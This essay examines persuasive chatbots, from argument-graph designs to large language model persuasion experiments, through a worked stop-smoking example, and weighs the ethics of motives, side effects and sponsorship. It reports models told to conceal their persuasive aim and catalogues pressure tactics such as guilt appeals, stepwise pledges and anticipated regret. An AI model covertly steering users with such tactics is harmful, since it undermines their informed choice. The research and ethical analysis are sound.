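# Ethical and legal limits on chatbots that persuade by argument

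## What these chatbots are and how they argue

An argumentative persuasive chatbot is a dialogue system that gives reasons and answers objections to change a user's belief or behaviour. Researchers have built such chatbots to argue for cycling to work, eating less meat, keeping university fees and taking a COVID-19 vaccine. The term "persuader" covers both the chatbot and the people behind it. The persuadee is the user, and the persuasion goal is the belief or action that the chatbot's makers want to bring about.

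The definition of these chatbots should include the people behind them, because someone has to be responsible for the result. In *Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots*, Al Anaissy, Vesic and Nevejans (2023) point out that a chatbot forms no intentions of its own and so cannot take responsibility for its methods or their consequences. They brought together research on persuasion, the law and the ethics of persuasive technology for this kind of chatbot because, in their view, its developers did not always know that work. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when they wrote, so their legal analysis is more dated than the rest of the paper.

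### Persuasion and its neighbours

Arguing is one of several ways to get a smoker to stop. Rational persuasion offers relevant reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. For example, a chatbot may cite figures on lung disease, which the smoker can check or dispute. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about the decision, for instance by wearing the smoker down with late-night messages, though philosophers disagree about its exact definition. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, through either a falsehood or a misleading selection of truths, such as quoting a stop-smoking course's successes and leaving out its dropouts. Coercion threatens a penalty for refusing, such as losing a place on the clinic's list. A nudge changes only how the choice is presented, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive, as when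 a clinic books all smokers into a class unless they opt out.

These categories overlap. Al Anaissy and colleagues count both lies and threatening information as manipulation, so their use of the word covers much of deception and coercion. An argument with a premise and a conclusion is also not necessarily rational persuasion. Anthony Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London who has worked on several of these chatbots, gives an example of an emotional argument in *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*: you have a good income, so you should feel guilty if you give nothing to an emergency appeal. It is open to dispute whether that offers a reason or merely applies pressure. Calling an exchange "argumentative" therefore describes its form without settling whether it is acceptable.

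### An invented case

Suppose a public health service puts a chatbot on its website that tries to persuade adult smokers, by argument, to quit. In a sponsored variant, also hypothetical, a maker of nicotine gum pays for the chatbot, which still argues for quitting but also recommends that company's gum. This variant is harder to judge than a chatbot that sold cigarettes, because nicotine gum is an ordinary aid to quitting. The smoker may well benefit from the advice, but the sponsor profits if the smoker follows it by buying the gum.

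### Arguments as a graph

In the older design, a chatbot's developers supply its arguments in advance. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) divides such a system into three parts. A domain model holds the arguments either side might use, a user model holds what the system has gathered or guessed about the person it is trying to persuade, and a dialogue engine applies the rules of the exchange and picks the next argument.

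The domain model is usually an argument graph of the kind that Phan Minh Dung proposed in 1995. Each point in the graph is an argument, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second. Dung's version doesn't record an argument's premises, source or truth. Some later graphs also include links for support.

Hadoux and Hunter (2019), in *Comfort or safety?*, give a three-argument example about smoking that the invented chatbot can use. A1, the persuasion goal, is that giving up smoking would be good for the smoker's health. A2 is the objection that giving up makes the smoker put on weight, which is bad for their health. A1 and A2 contradict each other, so each attacks the other. A3, that the smoker could take up a new sport and avoid the weight gain, attacks A2. The smoker could then add a fourth argument, A4, that they have a bad knee and cannot take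 up a sport, which attacks A3.

| Argument | Attackers | Result with all four arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A1: giving up would be good for my health | A2 | undecided |
| A2: giving up makes me gain weight | A1, A3 | undecided |
| A3: a new sport would keep the weight off | A4 | falls |
| A4: my knee rules out a new sport | none | stands |

A set of arguments defends an argument X if, for every attacker of X, some member of the set attacks that attacker. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) describes several of Dung's ways to use defence to decide which arguments to accept. The most cautious is the grounded extension. One computes it by starting with the empty set, adding every argument the set defends, and repeating until nothing changes.

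With only the first three arguments, the procedure accepts A3 first because nothing attacks it. A3 attacks A2, the only attacker of A1, so it defends A1, and the procedure accepts A1 too. The result is {A1, A3}, which upholds the case for stopping. When A4 is added, the procedure accepts it first because it has no attacker. But A4 does not attack A2, so it cannot defend A1. It cannot defend A2 either, because it attacks A3 but not A1. The procedure therefore ends at {A4} and leaves the conflict between the goal and the worry about weight unresolved.

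A more permissive answer is given by the preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attack and defend all their members. Here there are two coherent positions, {A1, A4} in favour of stopping and {A2, A4} against. To break the deadlock, the chatbot needs a fifth argument, for example that swimming would spare the knee. This attacks A4 and so reinstates A3. A3 then defeats A2, and A1 is accepted again.

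The result of this calculation depends entirely on what somebody put into the graph. In the three-argument version, the goal stands because nobody had written down the bad knee. An argument that stands has survived the recorded objections, but it may still be false or fail to persuade the smoker. Hadoux and Hunter therefore judge whether their chatbot has persuaded a user by asking her at the end how far she believes the goal, rather than by using Dung's calculation. Hadoux and colleagues add that, in some studies, such calculations modelled how people judge arguments rather poorly.

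### Moves and commitments

Formal dialogue systems determine who may say what and when, which a graph does not. Prakken (2006) reviewed these systems in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* and found that most share a small set of moves. A speaker can *claim* a proposition, ask *why* it holds, give reasons for it (*since*), *concede* it or *retract* it. Some systems also let a speaker *question* the other party about it. Moves can change a speaker's commitments, the propositions that the speaker has publicly stood by. Claiming or conceding a proposition adds it to the commitments, a *since* move adds at least the reasons, retracting a proposition removes it, and asking why changes nothing.

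In Prakken's example, Paul and Olga argue about whether Paul's car is safe. Paul claims that it is, Olga asks why, and Paul says that it has an airbag. Olga concedes that it does but claims that the car is not safe, since newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul concedes that the reports exist but replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga drops that argument and says instead that the car is unsafe because it has a high top speed. Paul then retracts his original claim, which means that Olga has won in the formal sense.

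Prakken notes that commitments need not match beliefs. For example, an accused person may defend his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Similarly, a smoker who types "fine, you're right" to get rid of the chatbot has conceded, but may not have changed their beliefs or behavior. Either party could lose the car dialogue, and Prakken says a good system should resolve disagreements fairly as well as effectively. The chatbots that researchers have built are lopsided by comparison. Hadoux and Hunter's chatbot has no move for retracting its goal. It argues that "you should cycle to work", and if it can no longer defend that, it switches to a second goal, that the government should invest in cycling.

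### Choosing the reply by the user's concern

A chatbot often has several stored arguments that answer the same objection. It usually chooses between them based on the user's concerns, which are things that matter to her and that she wants to keep or bring about. In Hadoux and Hunter's example, a doctor wants a student to exercise, but the student finds sport boring. The doctor could say that sport will help her study better or that it will help her make friends. If she ranks her degree above her social life, the doctor should choose the first argument.

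Their preference-based chatbot automates that choice. They created a graph of 51 arguments about cycling in the city and had volunteers label the arguments with eight types of concern, including time, safety, comfort and health. A second group of volunteers compared the concerns in pairs and took a short personality test. The researchers used these answers to build decision trees that predict which of two concerns a new user will care about more, based on the user's personality and demographic details. The chatbot states its goal and shows a menu of counterarguments. The user ticks any that apply, and the chatbot replies with arguments from the graph that address the concerns it predicts the user will rank highest. The exchange ends when the user ticks nothing or the graph contains no further reply.

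Ninety-nine people tried either this preference-based version or a baseline that chose its replies at random. Belief in the goal rose for 26% of the preference-based group and fell for 12%, compared with 22% and 24% of the baseline group. Most people's belief did not change. If the method helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of people whose belief fell. Hadoux and Hunter report the difference as statistically significant, but their test treats one group's results as fixed expected values. A comparison that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.27 on the same percentages, far above the usual threshold for significance. The study therefore demonstrates the design but provides only weak evidence that it persuades better than random replies.

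A menu also limits users to objections the designers thought of. The chatbot in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns* (Chalaguine and Hunter, 2020), which defended university fees in Britain, let users type freely. It looked for the stored argument closest in wording to what the user had typed, predicted the user's concern, and replied with a stored counterargument that addressed the same concern. When it found none, it used one of seven default arguments for keeping the fees. Of the 50 people who talked to this version, 23 moved towards its position, compared with 4 of the 50 who talked to a version that ignored concerns. This is much stronger evidence for the method than the cycling study offers. Still, an average chat contained twelve arguments from the chatbot, and seven of them were defaults that did not respond to anything specific the user had said.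 Only 15 of the 50 users said without qualification that they felt understood.

The same two researchers simplified the design for their 2021 COVID-19 vaccine chatbot, which Chalaguine described again in the 2024 PyCon DE talk *Can ChatGPT convince you to get a COVID19 vaccine?* People repeated the same few objections, mostly about side effects, long-term effects and the speed of development, so the graph could consist of concerns grouped around the chatbot's position. It had seven concerns at first and about twenty by the end, each with a handful of counterarguments that a health professional had checked.

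When the user types an objection, a simple statistical classifier predicts the concern behind it from its words. According to Al Anaissy and colleagues, the chatbot sends the first unused reply stored under that concern if the classifier's confidence is at least 40%. Below that level it sends one of three default replies, and once those have run out, the conversation ends at the next objection it cannot classify. Chalaguine's talk includes an example of a default reply. A user objected that a friend's mother had been vaccinated and caught COVID anyway. The chatbot had no such concern in its graph and answered that herd immunity would still let everyone go back to normal life. This was a slogan that didn't address the user's fair point about how well the vaccine worked. The researchers later added the concern to the graph.

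Chalaguine and Hunter recruited 300 people who were undecided about the vaccine or unlikely to take it. Of the 240 who chatted with the chatbot, 20% reported a more favourable stance afterwards and none a less favourable one. The other 60 read the arguments on a static web page, and a few of them moved from negative to neutral, but none became positive. The researchers recorded what people said immediately after the conversation and could not follow up on whether anyone got vaccinated.

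### From stored arguments to generated ones

A chatbot built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next, doesn't need a graph, a menu or stored replies, including default ones. The designer writes an instruction that states the persuasion goal and may also supply some facts. At each turn, the software passes this instruction and the conversation so far to the model, which composes a new reply. A smoker with a bad knee gets an answer that addresses it, even though the designer didn't anticipate the topic. The smoker can also ask questions, which the vaccine chatbot could not handle.

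Better coverage did not immediately lead to better arguments. Chalaguine took ten of the longer vaccine conversations, had ChatGPT write new replies to the same objections, and asked people to rate each version from one to five. The raters found the old chatbot more convincing in all but two cases, though by small margins. This is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be, because nobody was trying to change the raters' own minds and the models have improved a great deal since.

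The loss of control is more lasting. A health professional could read all of the vaccine chatbot's counterarguments before any user saw them. With a language model, a reviewer can read the instruction and a sample of the output, but the next user will still receive sentences that no one has read. The origin of an argument also becomes uncertain. Al Anaissy and colleagues observe that designers can label stored arguments with their source and persuasion strategy in advance, whereas generated arguments can be labelled only afterwards, and one possible source label is that the chatbot made the information up. Castagna and colleagues add that a chatbot that computes its replies from a graph can show which attack each reply answers, while the workings of a language model are opaque. Designers also lose advance control over tactics, because a language model can produce an appeal to guilt unprompted,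 whereas a graph contains one only if somebody wrote it.

People can check an older system's stored arguments before it uses them, but they do not always do so. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019), for example, collected arguments against eating meat from members of the public and did not establish whether they were true.

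When asked at PyCon DE about combining the two designs, Chalaguine suggested keeping tested, pre-written answers for common objections and letting a language model handle the rest. The stop-smoking chatbot would then use reviewed text to answer concerns about weight gain and cravings. But the model would answer the pregnant smoker, or the one with a heart condition who asks about gum, and an unreviewed sentence could do the most harm in those conversations. The sponsored variant would also be harder to audit with a language model than with a graph. An auditor could search a graph for every argument that mentions gum and see what the sponsor had paid for. With a language model, one line in the instruction favouring the brand can influence thousands of differently worded conversations, and the auditor would need both the instruction and the transcripts to find out how.

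## Estimating how strongly a chatbot will move beliefs and actions

The limits on a persuasive chatbot should be stricter or looser depending partly on how strongly it influences people. The studies of graph-based chatbots had a few dozen to a few hundred users each, too few to settle how strong that influence is. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on language models with thousands of people at a time. Many of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Almost all of this work concerns politics or charity. None of the experiments below measured whether anyone stopped smoking, so a health service has to judge which results also apply to health.

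### Shifts in opinion

The largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. After chats that averaged nine minutes, people stood 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the control group did. Among those who had initially disagreed, the difference was 15.2 points. The researchers originally reported 76,977 participants, but the corrected count is more than 42,000, the figure the Oxford researcher Felix Simon gives in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026).

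A shift of 9.4 points measures movement along a scale, not the share of people who changed sides. A smoker who moves from 60 to 70 on "I should stop this year" already agreed, and may do nothing about it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) counted changes of side. In two experiments with 19,145 people, seven models argued about the US minimum wage and about college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower fees for these students by 20.3 percentage points (pp), and a campaign video raised it by 13.5 pp. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp, compared with about 5.9 pp for a video tested in an earlier study. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the chats ran to a median of seven turns, so the results compare the two campaign tools as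 people would use them, but don't show which persuades better per minute.

### Facts as the main driver

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a conversation more persuasive by randomly assigning the models one of eight instructions. The plainest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while others told it to use storytelling, appeals to the user's moral values, or facts and evidence. Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction, as did "deep canvassing", a door-to-door campaigning technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

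The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. The instruction to use facts also made the claims less accurate. Giving the model personal details about the user added less than half a point of persuasion on average.

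Model size was a poor guide to how persuasive a chatbot would be. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Yet two releases of GPT-4o, which they assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the initial training. A health service that rents its model from a supplier could therefore find its chatbot noticeably more persuasive after a routine update, even if the service had not changed its own instruction.

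The evidence on facts is mixed. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall gain from it. It reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points and had already weakened GPT-4.1 in their first experiment. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but the differences were small relative to the margins of error. A designer therefore can't assume that an instruction that makes one model more persuasive will do the same for another.

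Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten tactics. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relation to how far people moved. Challenging or rebutting the user, as a chatbot does when it answers objections, was associated with smaller shifts. But a model has more to rebut when the user is resisting, so the resistance may explain both the rebuttals and the smaller shifts. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, and they warn against treating these results as causal.

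### What the back-and-forth adds

Even if facts account for much of a chatbot's persuasive effect, a web page may not persuade as well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a single 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Some of this advantage may come from quantity, since a conversation contains far more text. The chatbots in the experiments by Chen and colleagues typically wrote between 600 and 760 words.

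*Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) describes a fairer comparison, an older experiment by Sacha Altay and colleagues on genetically modified food. Altay's chatbot offered a menu of common objections and answered the ones the user picked. It improved attitudes more than a short description of the technology or a statement of the scientific consensus did, but no more than a page that showed all the objections and answers at once. People spent longer on that page than with the chatbot, and time spent explained part of the change in attitudes. Chatbot users mostly picked the objections they felt most strongly about, but being able to choose did not make the answers more convincing.

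Brand and Stafford tested the same idea on vaccines. They recruited 716 British adults who had earlier said they were against the COVID-19 vaccines or neutral about them. Half chose four question-and-answer dialogues to read, and the other half read four that a computer had picked at random. In the two groups combined, the share of people who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 53% to 44%. Those who chose their own questions changed their views no more than the rest. By the end, 66 fewer people refused but only 23 more said yes, so most of the change stopped short of acceptance. The study had no group that read nothing about vaccines, so some of the change might have come from answering the same questions twice.

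Neither experiment let people type freely, and interaction may help more when a language model can respond to a personal detail, such as a smoker's bad knee, than when people choose from a menu. Chalaguine and Hunter's vaccine chatbot, which accepted typed objections, beat a static page. Still, a health service should test its chatbot against a well-written page with the same arguments. If the page does as well, it has a strong advantage because a health professional can check every sentence on it.

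### From opinions to actions

A public health service cares more about whether smokers quit than about what they think of quitting. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. The control group instead chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers counted people as signing only if, after agreeing to sign, they entered their name and email address on a separate page and submitted the form.

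The conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points (pp) in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second. The second used newer models, some different petitions and instructions written to get people to act, so the larger effect has several possible causes. Effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, the share of a bonus payment that people gave to the petition's sponsor rose by 4.9 pp, or about 8 pence. People also clicked slightly more in a tedious task that earned money for the sponsor, but that result disappeared when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

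The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither differs reliably from zero, but both are based on very few data points. The 95% interval around the second figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The correlations also compare conditions rather than people, so they don't show that the people who signed were different from those who changed their minds.

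Better evidence comes from what the strategies did. The second experiment compared eight:

| Strategy | What the model tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | arouse empathy or moral outrage |
| Implementation intentions | get the person to plan when, where and how to act |
| Identity labelling | describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | move from shared values to an explicit pledge in small steps |
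| Anticipated regret | have the person imagine regretting not having acted |
| Information on the issue | give facts and evidence about the problem |
| Information on impact | show what one person's action achieves |
| Combined | choose freely among all of these |

All eight strategies increased signing. Signing rose by 23.7 pp with the combined strategy, 21.2 pp with planning and 20.6 pp with commitment escalation. Information on the issue raised it least, by 16.2 pp, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. In both experiments, opinions moved most in the conditions where people said they had learned most, but signing did not follow this pattern.

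The likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. New facts can move an opponent toward the middle, but someone in the middle has little reason to sign. Supporters already have a reason and need an occasion, which the chatbot provides by asking them to sign and making the next step concrete. Election campaigns have long distinguished in the same way between persuading voters and turning out existing supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' opinions seemed stable only because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

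For the stop-smoking chatbot, this suggests that reciting figures on lung disease will do little for a smoker who already wants to quit, and that helping her decide what to do on Monday morning may do more. The experiment doesn't support choosing the most forceful tactics. The best and worst strategies were only 7.5 percentage points apart, so a designer who rules out guilt and stepwise pledges on ethical grounds probably loses little of the effect. Throughout the experiment, the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so a chatbot that announces its aim may get different results.

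### Comparison with expert humans

A designer might also ask whether the chatbot is more persuasive than the human adviser it would replace or assist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The study did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

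| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them and had seen what it would have written in their place, but this did not help them enough to close the gap.

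The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around a minute and a half over each, whereas the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

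This fits the view that AI's advantage comes from the quantity of information it provides, but the number of claims cannot fully explain that advantage. The coaching results suggest that debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Restricting the chatbot's replies reduced its effect considerably, by about 4 of its 14 points, but it was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

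In the final experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. The canvassers had to type to strangers, without the voice and presence they normally rely on. The result is therefore better evidence about text chat, which the health service would be using, than about fundraising in general.

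### How long the effect lasts

Most of these measurements were taken minutes after the conversation. In the 2025 study of opinions, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The contest with expert humans has a longer follow-up, from September 2026, in which 2,782 of the people who had discussed political issues rated their views again, typically ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the people from the charity experiment another £1 after about four and a half months, and could no longer detect any effect of the AI or the canvassers on how much they donated.

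A small lasting effect from one nine- or fourteen-minute chat is still notable, and it suggests participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a smoker has to refuse cigarettes for months, and none of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Getting people to talk at all

The researchers paid everyone in the large experiments, usually about £12 an hour, and participants had to stay for at least two turns. Outside a survey, most people would close the chat window. Simon argues that persuading people is now easier than getting their attention. The petition experiments are consistent with this, since the choice of strategy made little difference once people were in the conversation.

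The cost of persuading one person with a chatbot is roughly the cost of getting one person into a conversation, divided by the share of people the conversation changes. Running the model adds little. If a clinic spent £4 on advertising for each completed chat, and 10% of users booked an appointment they would not have booked without the chat, each extra booking would cost £40. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used simulations to estimate that political campaigns would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with chatbots, compared with $100 with traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform campaigning, and they concluded that the threat to democracy was small for the time being because reaching people at scale is difficult. Newer models persuade better, but this lowers the cost only if people are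 still willing to talk to them.

A health service has an advantage over a campaign because smokers come to its website on their own. But many of these visitors will already be thinking about quitting, so they resemble the petitions' prior supporters. Few of the smokers who most need convincing will ever open the page.

### An estimate for the stop-smoking chatbot

Suppose the health service builds its chatbot on a current language model and a smoker talks with it for several minutes. Similar conversations moved political opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Smokers have heard the health case many times, and those who already agree have little room to move, so 5 points is a more sensible estimate of the change in their belief that they should quit. Most of that change may fade within a year.

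Booking a call with a stop-smoking adviser is closer to signing a petition, because it is free, takes a minute and can be done on the same screen. The effects of 12.8 and 19.7 pp in the petition experiments are best taken as the top of the range, because participants were paid, gave the chatbot their full attention and weren't told its purpose. A cautious guess is 5 to 15 pp among smokers who finish the conversation. If 1,000 people visit the page, 100 of them finish a chat and the effect is 10 pp, the service gains ten bookings.

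The stop-smoking service should not expect to gain ten ex-smokers, because quitting is harder than signing a petition. A petition needs one decision, and the signature counts even if the signer later forgets it. A smoker has to decide again every day, despite withdrawal, habit and friends who smoke, and one bad evening can undo the effort. Persuasion is also less likely to be enough, because many people who fully intend to stop are addicted and fail. Hackenburg and colleagues describe signing as a relatively low-cost act and leave open whether their results extend to harder ones such as dieting or vaccination. The service should not use the petition figures to claim any effect on quitting until a trial has checked months later who is still not smoking.

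The same caution would be a mistake for the sponsored variant. Buying a packet of gum is also a single, easy act that the user can complete on the spot, and a smoker who has just decided to quit is already sympathetic to the idea. The petition results therefore carry over better to the sponsor's sales than to the health service's own goal. Anyone assessing that chatbot should use the high figures to plan its safeguards and the low ones to estimate its health benefits.

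## Deciding whether the aim is acceptable

A chatbot can be built for a bad goal even if it persuades hardly anyone, and the backers of one built for a good goal may want something else from it. The designer should therefore examine the goal and the backers before choosing arguments. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), two researchers at Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab, judge an act of persuasion by the persuader's motives, the methods and the outcomes. Later writers on the subject often start from their short article, *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*.

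### Motives, methods and outcomes

A motive is the reason for wanting an outcome, so people who share a goal can have different motives. In the article's example, three people try to get a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants to improve the stranger's life, another needs to raise the family farm's income, and the third secretly hopes the stranger will eat a bad fruit and fall ill. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander praise the first motive and object to the last. They consider the farm motive more neutral, so their verdict on it depends more on the methods, the outcome and the culture's attitude to commerce. Much the same applies to the maker of nicotine gum. Its wish to sell gum is a reason to examine everything else about the sponsored chatbot more closely, but it does not make the chatbot wrong.

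The article turns this scheme into eight principles for designers. The intended outcome must be one that would be acceptable if a person had argued for it without technology, or if it had come about without persuasion. The motives must be acceptable in ordinary persuasion. Designers must take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome. Two principles protect privacy, one requires disclosure and one forbids misinforming users. The last, the "golden rule", is that designers should not try to persuade others of anything they would not agree to be persuaded of themselves. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander treat the principles as risk factors. A design that breaks one needs closer scrutiny, and the more it breaks, the more likely it is to be wrong.

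Stopping smoking easily passes the test of intended outcomes, because a doctor may argue for it face to face and a smoker who quits unprompted has done nothing wrong. Predictable outcomes are harder to judge. If the stranger in the fruit example dies of a rare allergy to kumquats, the persuader is not responsible, but would be if the allergy were common. Designers earn praise only for good outcomes they intended, but they are at fault for bad outcomes they intended or should have foreseen.

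Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues (2007) add in *Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology* that designers in such a case owe users a warning. Software that promotes condoms, for example, should at least warn them about latex allergy. Tobacco smoke speeds up the breakdown of some medicines, so a smoker who quits may need a lower dose. Doctors know this, which makes it predictable, so the stop-smoking chatbot should also tell anyone on regular medication to speak to a doctor or pharmacist.

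### Effects that nobody intended

A designer who checks only for known hazards will miss subtler effects. In *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2009) argues that technologies shape how people see the world and act in it, whether or not their makers meant them to. He calls this mediation. Al Anaissy and colleagues summarise it as amplifying some perceptions and weakening others, and encouraging some actions and discouraging others.

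One of Verbeek's examples is the FoodPhone, a service for people trying to lose weight. Users photograph everything they eat and receive a calorie count. Verbeek finds nothing wrong with its aim or its method, but it could make meals with friends awkward, and it could worsen an eating disorder by fixing the user's attention on food. He also discusses a gauge that helps drivers save fuel, which may leave them feeling environmentally responsible when they could have taken the train.

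The stop-smoking chatbot could have similar effects without making any false arguments. If it repeatedly rebuts worries about weight gain, a user with a history of eating disorders may become more anxious about her weight. A smoker who cuts down to five cigarettes a day may feel that she has done enough. Another may feel that she has "talked to someone" and never ring the human adviser.

Verbeek's point makes the principle about predictable outcomes more demanding. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander say that prediction requires substantial user testing, which makes it harder for designers to escape blame for side effects by not looking for them. Verbeek also wants designers to anticipate side effects at the drafting stage, and to change or abandon the design if necessary. He admits that this will not catch everything. For example, he reports that low-energy light bulbs raised electricity use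 because they were so cheap to run that people left them on and lit up their gardens.

According to *Persuasive Backfiring* (2016), budget limits, market testing and politics often radically change interventions that had a solid theoretical basis. The health service should therefore repeat its review on the version it releases. Once users report a side effect, the service can no longer call it unpredictable.

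### Who gains and who loses

In 2003 B. J. Fogg, in *Persuasive Technology*, offered a procedure for working through cases like this. The assessor lists everyone with a stake in the technology, then what each has to gain and what each has to lose. The next steps are to identify who has the most to gain and who has the most to lose, and to weigh those gains and losses in terms of values. Finally, the assessor acknowledges the values and assumptions behind the analysis. For the health service's own chatbot, the lists might look like this:

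| Stakeholder | May gain | May lose |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | health, years of life, money once spent on cigarettes | a pleasure, some weeks of comfort, confidence if the attempt fails |
| Family and housemates | cleaner air, a healthier relative | some peace during withdrawal |
| Health service | fewer smoking-related illnesses to treat | the cost of the chatbot, public trust if it advises badly |
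| Human advisers | bookings from smokers who decide to quit | work, if the chatbot replaces them |
| Tobacco companies and shops | nothing | sales |

The smoker has the most to gain. Tobacco companies may have the most money to lose, but their revenue from an addictive and deadly product should carry little weight against her health, so the only serious losses are her own. The analysis depends on the assumption that a longer life is worth more than the pleasure of smoking, which some smokers would dispute.

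The sponsor's money adds new entries:

| Stakeholder | May also gain | May also lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gum maker | sales, the health service's apparent endorsement | its payment, its reputation if the deal looks dishonest |
| Smoker | an aid that may help her quit | the price of the gum, the chance to hear about a better option |
| Health service | funding | independence, trust in its other advice |
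| Makers of other aids | nothing | customers whom their products would have suited better |

The smoker still has the most at stake, but the sponsor now earns money on every packet of gum she buys, whether or not she quits. Their interests coincide if gum is what she needs, but not if she could stop without it, if a patch or a prescription medicine would suit her better, or if she goes on chewing gum for years. UX Magazine's *Towards an Ethics of Persuasion* describes Fogg's weighing step as a search for inequities between stakeholders. The inequity here is that the sponsor profits even if gum was the wrong choice, while the smoker bears the consequences.

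The chatbot can cause this harm without making any false claim about gum. *Can health technologies be "care optimizers"?*, which applies Verbeek's ideas to digital health, observes that software guides clinicians' choices when it presents some treatments and excludes others. A smoker knows less than a clinician about which treatments are missing, so a chatbot that mentions only gum would probably steer her more. She is also likely to assume that a health service's chatbot works in her interest. *Everyday things & persuasive technology* (2005) quotes Fogg making a similar point, that people expect their mobile phones to serve them and that it would be "a type of betrayal" if the phones served someone else.

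Al Anaissy and colleagues say persuasive chatbots should carry no offers, promotions, advertisements or branding, which would rule out the sponsored variant. Their rule is easy to check, but it would also forbid an openly commercial chatbot that sold a good product honestly. The farm example supports a less strict rule, under which the health service could accept the money if the chatbot covers every suitable aid, names no brands, and follows an order of recommendations set by clinicians with no tie to the sponsor. A simple check is whether the chatbot would give the same smoker the same advice if nobody had paid. The sponsor may well lose interest on those terms, which would suggest that it wanted to influence the advice.

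### Designers' tastes and users' interests

The golden rule is easy to remember, but its result depends on what the designer wants. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe a case in which it is too strict. A father who smokes a pack a day builds a technology to persuade his teenage son to quit, although he would not accept such persuasion himself. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander decline to condemn him, especially since addiction may explain the contradiction.

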